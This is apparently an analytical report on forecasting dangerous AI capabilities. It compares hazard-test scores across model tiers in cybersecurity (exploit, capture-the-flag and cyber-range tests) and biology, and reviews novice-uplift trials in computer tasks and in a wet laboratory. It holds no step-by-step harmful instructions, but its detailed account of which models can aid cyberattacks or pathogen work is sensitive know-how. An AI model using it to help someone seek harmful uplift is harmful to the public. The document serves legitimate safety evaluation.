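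Later evidence also supports the idea of a general measure of ability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of predicting the scores of 38 models on six tests. Predictions from Ruan and colleagues' single general measure were typically off by about 7 points, compared with 10 for training compute and 15 for release date. The most accurate way to forecast the best models of a later period was to predict general ability from release date, then test scores from general ability. One reason to use dates is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. A formula fitted to an older family of models leaves this out, so Pimpale and colleagues warn that it would underestimate future models.

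Howe forecast when a skill would appear within a training run, but found that his results did not always carry over to new conditions. In 466 runs of small models on arithmetic and handwritten digits, alarm settings that worked on either task failed on the other.

The philosopher Havlík thinks it is "very difficult and probably impossible" to predict a model's abilities in advance. He compares models to certain simple computer simulations whose later states nobody can work out without running them. The successful forecasts count against the strongest reading of this claim, since researchers did predict some scores without training the larger model. But in every case they had chosen the task beforehand. None of these methods can give a developer a list of the new things its next model will be able to do, and the developer won't test for a threat that nobody has thought of.

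### A forecast for cybersecurity

Snell and colleagues mention biological risk and malicious software as reasons to want forecasts, but neither they nor Ruan and colleagues made one for a dangerous ability. Pimpale and colleagues did publish a forecast in a hazardous domain. They tested 17 models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and predicted how well the best models would perform by January 2026.

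They used a variant of the two-step approach, starting from release dates because many companies no longer publish their training compute. They used these dates to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and then used the rating to predict its Cybench score. The predicted scores were 55% for models with a simple set of tools and 66% for models with the best publicly available elicitation.

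They suspected that the gap between those two figures was small because few people had tried hard to get good results on Cybench. On a software engineering test that had attracted much more effort, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of problems with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. A forecast based on modest elicitation can therefore be far too low even if the trend is right. They also did not account for models that improve by reasoning longer before answering, and say their forecasts may be too conservative as a result.

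This forecast is for the best model available at a given date, whoever makes it. It does not start from a small model's failure, and a developer could not use it to tell whether the larger model in the same family will succeed. Developers that have run the same hazard tests on both sizes of model provide more direct evidence of that.

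## Hazard tests on large and small models of one family

Before releasing the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, OpenAI ran many of the same hazard tests on the smaller models, Terra and Luna, as on the flagship, Sol. It treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI, this was the first time it had rated smaller, faster members of a family High in any domain it tracks.

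OpenAI treats a model as High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, a High model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. All three models exceed these thresholds, but by different amounts.

### Small gaps on biology questions

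OpenAI uses four biology tests to help decide whether a model gets a High rating. One has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. In ProtocolQA, from the research group FutureHouse, the model has to say how to fix an error that was added to a published laboratory procedure. OpenAI uses 108 of these questions and removes the answer options to make them harder. Another test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. The last, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions on unpublished procedures that scientists have used in their laboratories.

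On three of the tests, the threshold is a score that about one expert in five would exceed. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI based the threshold on only 12 experts, so it depends heavily on the best two or three. The threshold on the tacit knowledge test is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is taken as the group's answer.

The table shows the highest score in the GPT-5.6 family on each test. It also shows scores for two models in the next family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra is the flagship of the GPT-6 family, and Sol is now a lower tier.

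| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | 45.3% | 38.6% |

All three GPT-5.6 models beat the virology threshold, and all three fell short on ProtocolQA. OpenAI ran the four tests again when it released new versions of Sol and Luna in August. According to the system card for that release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), both models exceeded the same three thresholds, so the number of passes did not distinguish the flagship from the cheapest tier.

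The tacit knowledge test cannot rank the tiers. Terra had the highest score in July, and Luna scored 83.0% in August, beating Sol. The test has 60 questions, so each is worth 1.7 percentage points. OpenAI also counts every refusal as a right answer to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, from 65% to 83.8%. OpenAI suspects that the test has become too easy to separate recent models.

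In the GPT-6 family, Luna scores less than 2 points below Sol on virology and about 10 points below it on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. Each model exceeds only two of the four thresholds, but OpenAI treats both as High. The rating is therefore a precautionary judgment, and a model can keep it even if it scores lower than its predecessor.

The tiers differ more on ordinary biology research. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that Sol scored 59.9% and Luna 51.2% on LifeSciBench, a test of life science research tasks. On GeneBench Pro, which requires long analyses of genetic data, Sol scored 28.7%, Terra 23.3% and Luna 10.8%. A developer who looked only at question-and-answer tests would miss most of that gap.

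### Larger gaps on cyberattack tests

OpenAI published exact scores for all three tiers on four cybersecurity tests. The capture-the-flag test has 63 puzzles in which a model must break into a practice system or program to find hidden text. In SEC-Bench Pro, a model must find vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in web browsers. In ExploitBench, a model starts from a known vulnerability in such software and gets credit for each step toward a full attack. In ExploitGym, a model also starts from a known vulnerability but gets credit only for a working attack.

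| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

The order of the tiers is the same on every test, and Luna never scores near zero, so the differences are of degree. Sol's odds of success, the measure that Ruan and colleagues used in their formula, are about five times Luna's on capture-the-flag and less than four times Luna's on ExploitGym, which is harder. In raw scores, Luna seems to fall further behind on the harder tests, with 88% of Sol's score on capture-the-flag and only 37% on ExploitGym, but the capture-the-flag gap looks small because Sol has almost no room left to improve there.

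The ExploitGym scores in the table don't all use the same time limit. Sol, the flagship, scored 33.7% with six hours and 24.9% with two, while GPT-5.5 scored 15.1% with two. The announcement's table does not give the limits for Terra and Luna. If they had two hours, Terra was less than 2 points behind Sol at the same limit, and the gap of more than 10 points in the table is mostly due to Sol's extra time.

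OpenAI noticed that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, and Luna about as well as GPT-5.4, so moving down one tier was roughly like going back one generation. A small model's score can therefore give little warning of a larger model's abilities. If Luna had been the only GPT-5.6 model available for testing, its results would have suggested that the family was no better at cyberattacks than a model two generations old.

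### Scenarios that only the larger model completes

The August models failed outright on some of the longer exercises that OpenAI ran. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, a model has to plan an attack and carry it through several stages. OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at each of 13 scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if any attempt succeeded. Luna passed 8 of the 13. Sol passed 10 of the 12 for which it has results, and Luna passed the remaining one.

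Sol completed three scenarios that Luna did not. They involved reverse engineering a program, evading software that detects intruders, and using a leaked access credential. Both models failed two others. Luna's results match GPT-5.4's, except that GPT-5.4 also passed the reverse engineering scenario, which again places the cheapest tier about two generations behind.

A "fail" here doesn't mean the model has no ability. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would fail all 16 attempts nearly one time in five, and even a true success rate of 17% would be hard to rule out. So Luna might complete some of the three scenarios with more attempts. The failures also don't all follow model size or release date. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 passed one of the scenarios that Sol failed, while GPT-5.4, which came out between them, failed it too. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model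 passes that scenario, and some of these results may be luck.

The August Luna also fell below OpenAI's threshold on CVE-Bench, a test of whether models can consistently find and exploit flaws in web applications, while Sol scored above it. CVE-Bench is one of two automated tests that OpenAI links to the High level in cybersecurity. Luna passed the other, capture-the-flag, and OpenAI kept Luna's High rating. A rule that required passing both tests would have given Luna a lower rating than Sol.

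### Reasoning from the flagship down

OpenAI tested whether the July models reached Critical by having Sol search for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-protected software and try to turn them into attacks. Sol found promising flaws but never produced a complete attack that would count as Critical. OpenAI did not report the same test for Terra and Luna. It reasoned that they did not reach Critical either, because they are smaller than Sol and did worse on tests such as capture-the-flag.

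This inference runs from a larger model to a smaller one. It is much safer than the reverse inference, which a developer makes when a small model fails and a larger one is still in training, because it assumes only that the smaller model is no better than the larger one at the task. The four cybersecurity tests support that assumption, but it doesn't always hold. Terra beat Sol by 14.5% to 9.7% on a test of improving the training of a small language model, and it also had the best tacit knowledge score. The assumption remains unchecked for dangerous abilities that a developer has measured only in its flagship.

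OpenAI used a similar argument in September. It did not run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because that model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached Critical.

The GPT-6 family also shows that smaller models' results can be a very poor guide to a larger model's abilities. OpenAI tested whether models could develop working attacks on vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. Luna completed none of the challenges and Sol reached 5.5% at best, while Astra, which OpenAI treats as Critical in cybersecurity, reached 31.5%. On another test, with 22 targets, Luna and Sol each succeeded on one target and Astra on ten. The two smaller models' results on that second test gave no sign that Astra would do ten times as well.

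ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, might have provided a warning. GPT-6 Luna scored 43.4% on it and Sol 81.7%, so both could do much of the work involved in an attack. But OpenAI suspects that these scores are too high, because the vulnerabilities are older and may have been in the models' training data. The test with recent vulnerabilities removes most of that advantage and also requires working attacks, so either change could explain Luna's drop from 43.4% to zero. A developer would need a test that uses recent vulnerabilities and gives partial credit to know how close Luna was to a working attack.

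### Nova Premier and Nova Pro

Amazon published a similar comparison a year earlier, with fewer models and weaker results. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier, the company's most capable model at the time, with Nova Pro, an earlier, lower-tier model, on four biology and chemistry tests.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses four-choice questions to test knowledge related to dangerous work. Its makers removed the most sensitive material before publication. Amazon used the biology part, which has 1,273 questions, and the chemistry part, which has 408. Amazon also used ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory procedures that OpenAI adapted, but kept the answer options. BioLP-bench also asks models to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it requires written answers, which another language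 model grades.

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova Pro | Gap in points | Premier's odds of success compared with Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 84% | 82% | 2 | 1.2 times |
| WMDP, chemistry | 66% | 63% | 3 | 1.1 times |
| ProtocolQA | 48% | 34% | 14 | 1.8 times |
| BioLP-bench | 23% | 10% | 13 | 2.7 times |

Krishna and colleagues call the gains on WMDP "modest but reliable", which is generous, because two equally good models would differ by as much at least one time in six on tests of this length, assuming their mistakes are independent of each other. The gap on BioLP-bench is much harder to explain by chance, although the benchmark's 800 questions come from only 11 procedures.

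Nova Pro scored almost as high as Nova Premier on WMDP but was much worse at finding what had gone wrong in a procedure. The odds in the last column make it unlikely that the two gaps differ only because some scores were near the ceiling. A developer who tested the smaller model on WMDP alone would have predicted the larger model's WMDP score almost exactly but learned very little about its ability to find errors in a procedure. WMDP tests whether a model can recognize the right answer among four options, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could help someone in a laboratory.

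The scores also can't be compared with OpenAI's, even on tests with the same name. On ProtocolQA, Nova Premier scored 48% by choosing answers from a list, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% but had to write its answers.

In cybersecurity, Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on theory questions, but its success rate on 40 capture-the-flag puzzles did not improve. Krishna and colleagues conclude that more knowledge did not make the model better at real attacks, but their examples suggest that safeguards may also explain the result. In one puzzle, Premier had worked out an approach when a safety filter stopped it from writing the last step, and the researchers think that safety training held it back in others. The test therefore measured what the model would do with its safeguards on. If the same filters also stopped Nova Pro, the two models could get equal scores even if their abilities differed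 greatly. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by testing cybersecurity ability with reduced safeguards.

### Small models that match older flagships

A comparison of two tiers goes out of date quickly. Terra beat the previous generation's GPT-5.5 on all four cybersecurity tests in the table above. Luna beat GPT-5.5 on one of the four and on LifeSciBench.

In May 2026, before the July ratings, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, its first Instant model to be rated High in both cybersecurity and the biology and chemistry domain. Instant models spend little time reasoning before they answer, but they aren't necessarily smaller, which is presumably why OpenAI still described the July ratings as a first.

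By November, a cheaper model had again caught up with a recent flagship. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and Astra $8. The independent tester Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of two and a half months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

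Its hazard rating rose too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both tiers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarizes the ratings.

| Domain | GPT-6 Sol (September) | GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | High |

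In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity and not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next Sol model, eight weeks later, was Critical. A company that had planned its safeguards for the cheaper tier around the September result would have had to replace them within two months.

The two GPT-6.2 models differ in rating only on AI self-improvement, which concerns their ability to do AI research. Sharing a rating in the other domains does not mean they are equally dangerous there. The three GPT-5.6 models also shared their ratings, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high as Luna on ExploitBench. Some of the newest biology tests cover only Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes one in which two pandemic experts found Astra weak at coming up with new threats, and there is little reason to expect GPT-6.2 Sol to do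 better.

General ability is an imperfect guide to when a small model will catch up with a larger one in a hazardous domain. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on general benchmarks and in its cybersecurity rating. But Luna beat GPT-5.5 on a broad test of long professional tasks, by 50.3% to 46.9%, while scoring 15 points lower than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. So a small model that trails an old flagship on general tests could already be ahead of it in a hazardous domain.

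The name "Sol" also referred to OpenAI's most capable model in July but to a model below the flagship by September. Comparing "Sol" across those months therefore means comparing a large model with a smaller one. The flat cybersecurity scores could equally mean that OpenAI made no progress or that it learned to get the same ability from a cheaper model.

### Siblings that are not independent

When one developer tests several tiers of a model family at the same time and in the same way, the results are good evidence of how much those tiers differ on those tests. They are much weaker evidence of what a larger model will do, because nobody outside the company knows what made the tiers different.

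OpenAI describes the training of the GPT-5.6 models together, in general terms, and doesn't give their sizes or training compute. Without those figures, nobody can plot the scores of Luna, Terra and Sol against size or compute and extend the trend to a fourth model. Prices are a poor substitute for sizes, because a company can set prices according to demand or how efficiently it runs a model.

The smaller models may also owe some of their ability to the larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova Premier as such a teacher. If a developer makes its small models this way, the large model already exists before they can be tested, so their hazard scores can't give early warning about it. A small model might also succeed at a task that a model of its size could not have learned alone, or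 fail only because the teacher's outputs did not cover the subject.

Nova Pro came out before Nova Premier, so its scores were available first. But Amazon may have improved its data and methods between the two releases, and the 13-point gap between the models on BioLP-bench could come from those changes as much as from size. Better-controlled machine learning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know each model's size and training data. A developer has the same information about its own models and could run the same hazard tests on a series that differs only in size.

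Outsiders often can't check even the tests themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded three companies' reports on how fully they describe their biology and chemistry tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. With so many details missing, a gap of a few points between one company's small model and another's large one could easily come from differences in question wording, tools or the number of attempts. Even one company's reported scores for the same model can differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro in July's announcement and up to 79.1% in September's system card, a difference almost as large as the gap between Terra and Luna.

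## Biology tests of successive models, 2025 to 2026

In biology, researchers have tested both models and the people who use them through nearly two years of new releases. In rough order, models did well on exam questions, then on questions about laboratory work that had gone wrong. By mid-2025 they also helped untrained people answer such questions at a computer, but the same generation of models made little measurable difference in a real laboratory.

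### Exam questions

General-purpose models learn biology as part of their general training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions of virology and genetics. By 2025, even Amazon's lower-tier Nova Pro answered 82% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

Companies used to rely on written tests partly for reassurance, because a model that knew less than biology experts was unlikely to be a good substitute for one. In an essay published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial described below writes that models began to outperform experts on such tests in early 2025 and now do so on most of them. High scores don't provide that reassurance, but they also can't show how dangerous a model is.

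### The Virology Capabilities Test

Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that Esvelt co-founded, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments that leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Tests of this kind list four to ten statements per question, so random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on the shortest lists and about 0.1% on the longest.

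Experts averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even on questions from their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025 and outperformed 94% of the virologists it was compared with. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year.

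The most recent results come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the VCT and an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, roughly 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on a similar test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized biological knowledge. SecureBio describes these as mixed changes rather than "a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

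The longer-term scores don't look like a sudden jump either. The odds of a right answer roughly doubled between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, over more than a year and a half. All-or-nothing scoring also makes the gains look larger than they are. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of individual statements correctly would match the experts' score of 22%. Matching o3's score would take 85% accuracy on individual statements, and matching Astra's would take 91%.

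SecureBio's finding is only limited evidence against sharp steps. It compares two flagship models released about two and a half months apart, and a sharp step could occur between models that differ more. An average over many questions can also hide a sudden gain in one skill. Small differences between reports mean little because testers use different versions of the VCT and treat refusals differently. SecureBio excludes questions that a model refused to answer, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the questions without images, which leaves out 172 of the 279.

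### OpenAI's forecast from o3

In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High in biology, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He gave no date. He was worried about people without a biology background reproducing threats that experts already know, and said models were not yet creating entirely new ones.

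The forecast came true within about a month, by OpenAI's own ratings. The company treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, and did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. A year later it gave that rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest.

This forecast was much easier than one based on a small model's failure, because OpenAI was extrapolating from a model that had nearly reached the High threshold. o3 already scored twice as high as virologists on the VCT. OpenAI also decided for itself whether the forecast had come true. When it released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

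Anthropic had made a similar decision in May, strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Both companies' tests could no longer exclude the danger, which may happen well before a model is actually dangerous.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models helped 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one coding task, either with models or without.

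All participants could search the internet. Those given models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

The study is best known for finding that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. But the range Zhang and colleagues give for this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares odds of success instead of success rates. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

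On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which put them above the experts' 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of questions about dangerous pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. Novices with models also did better on a measure that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create these gains.

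Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key research paper, so nobody had to find it. A model may help someone less if they already have the right document.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time while the experts had at most half an hour per question. Only ten novices worked on the written tests. Some participants had experience evaluating or prompting models and may have been better than most novices at getting answers from them.

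Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models scored 60.5% by themselves, while novices with models scored 42.2%, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. They were also overconfident, averaging only about 45% when they said they were completely certain. In a laboratory, a confident wrong answer can waste days of work.

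### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of whether this help carries over to practical work took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The scientists who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

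The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, whose five tasks covered skills useful for building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, participants produced a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

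| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without (the internet group). Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

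More detailed measurements were more favorable to the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. Participants with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

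The number of people who completed all three tasks could miss a real gain on each task, as other all-or-nothing scores can, but it also better reflects what an attacker would need.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The forecasters included "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

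| Median forecast | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Participants with models used much the same generation of systems as those in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so a change of model can't explain why only one study found a large effect. The tasks differed, and so did the help people needed. Most of the VCT-style questions describe the problem in technical language and list the possible answers, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

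The trial tested some of the models that companies had decided to treat as potentially dangerous. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. The trial's result suggests that the High rating came before a large gain in what novices could do in practice. It does not show that the precautions were mistaken, since a precaution only requires that a company cannot rule out the danger, and the trial could not rule out a moderate effect.

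### What the models had told the novices

Scientists often attribute such results to a lack of tacit knowledge. Better models might not help much if that stopped the novices, but they could help considerably if the cause was bad advice from the models.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND investigated this using conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focused on the DNA task, where participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a way to join them before starting the practical work. A capable model should be able to make these choices from the information provided.

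The notebooks showed that 29 of the 60 participants who had models and requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Of the others, 27 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four had the right materials but the wrong method. The original records had made practical skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and only 12 went on to complete the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials.

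On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials, or about 21%, succeeded at the practical part. On the new count, it was 12 of 29, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%, since nobody knows how the others would have done with a sound plan. People who found the right plan may also have been more careful or able than those who didn't.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models sent their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right things. Bad advice can't fully explain the failures, though, because more than four-fifths of the internet group also failed the DNA task without using a model.

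Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that they handle poorly written questions better. Both improvements would especially help novices, who are less able to spot an error or ask a precise question.

### Did the null result point to a later threshold?

The reanalysis is a good reason to think that a repeat of the trial with newer models would find more uplift, because it identifies a step that models failed in 2025 and could do better in 2026. Anthropic describes an earlier change of this kind. In 2023, researchers found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with models and plans they wrote with the internet alone. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, biodefense experts judged that people using Claude 4 models wrote much better plans than people without them. The two experiments were not identical,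 and Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trials, so the models' progress may not account for all of the change.

By a rough calculation, better advice could have doubled the success rate on the DNA task, from 12 of the 77 participants to about 25 (32%). This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have had a workable plan and that 41% of them would then have succeeded. But a person has to succeed at all three core tasks, and only 18% of the group produced the virus. Unless models also helped more with that task, better DNA plans could not raise overall completion above 18%.

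Newer models still make mistakes in planning this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can produce complete plans for assembling DNA. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and left 14 of 50 planning tasks unsolved after ten attempts at each. It usually failed because of an error that an experienced biologist would have caught while checking the plan, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge. These tasks may be harder than those in the trial, which Hong and colleagues had simplified, so the result doesn't contradict Rodriguez and colleagues. But it does make it unlikely that a novice could follow a 2026 model's plan without checking it. A mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could achieve similar results at lower cost, so model size may not be the main obstacle.

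After learning the trial's result, the forecasters expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, so they may have attributed more of the failure to a lack of practical skill than they would now. Parry and colleagues also note that models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

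No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so its null result can't yet be called an early sign of a threshold. Even if a repeat found a large effect, two trials a year apart would not show whether the change was gradual. The finer measurements from 2025 suggest a gradual change, because people with models already got slightly further at almost every step.

Repeating the trial for each new model would be impractical. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. A company can run written tests in that time but not an eight-week trial. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check how well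 the quicker tests predict practical help. Until that happens, companies have to judge new models partly from what novices achieved with much older ones.

### A forecast for late 2026

Another forecast, posted online in October 2025, gave dates for several levels of biological ability. Under this forecast, models would be able to give novices basic help with known threats, roughly OpenAI's High level, by late 2025. By late 2026, they would be able to give experts advanced help with developing new threats, which corresponds to OpenAI's Critical level.

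The forecast's first date, the end of 2025, is hard to check. OpenAI had been treating models as High since July, but as a precaution, and the only large laboratory trial used models from before the forecast. Models had already reached the forecast level if that means companies were no longer willing to rule it out, but nobody has shown that they reached it by the end of 2025 as measured by what novices can do in a laboratory.

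So far the second date looks too early. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, not Critical, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Turner quotes a test in which two pandemic experts found Astra weak at coming up with new threats, but they deliberately asked short, open-ended questions to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much Astra could help an expert, and Esvelt's experience with Sonnet suggests that persistent expert questioning can produce much better answers.

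The forecaster had reasoned partly from progress in software. Models that could complete programming tasks that take a person about eight hours might also give experts substantial help with biology. The forecaster expected models to complete such tasks half the time by about April 2026 and reliably by December. Models did at least that well in software. In November, METR found that the best public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. But the companies did not raise their biology ratings to Critical. General progress was thus a poor guide to when models would reach this threshold, at least as the companies judge it.

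Their judgment could change as the tests improve. OpenAI has begun to test whether models can predict the results of unpublished experiments and carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work. It has not yet decided what result on the simulated work would be concerning.

### From test scores to real danger

Critics of these tests object that even a good result is far from a real attack. Turner (2026) reviews that gap in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

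The laboratory trial is closer to reality but also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Participants worked on five separate tasks and did not have to combine the results into one project. Completing all five would have shown useful skills, but not the ability to set up a laboratory or finish a real project alone.

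The trial might also understate what models make possible. METR notes that many people may be slow to learn how to use models well, and that others could build tools that make the models easier to use. In the trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a model might have helped diagnose a problem from one. But people who used models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, so more practice might not have been enough.

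In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) respond more directly to the claim that inexperience protects against misuse. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. This last claim matters most, but a trial with harmless materials can't settle it.

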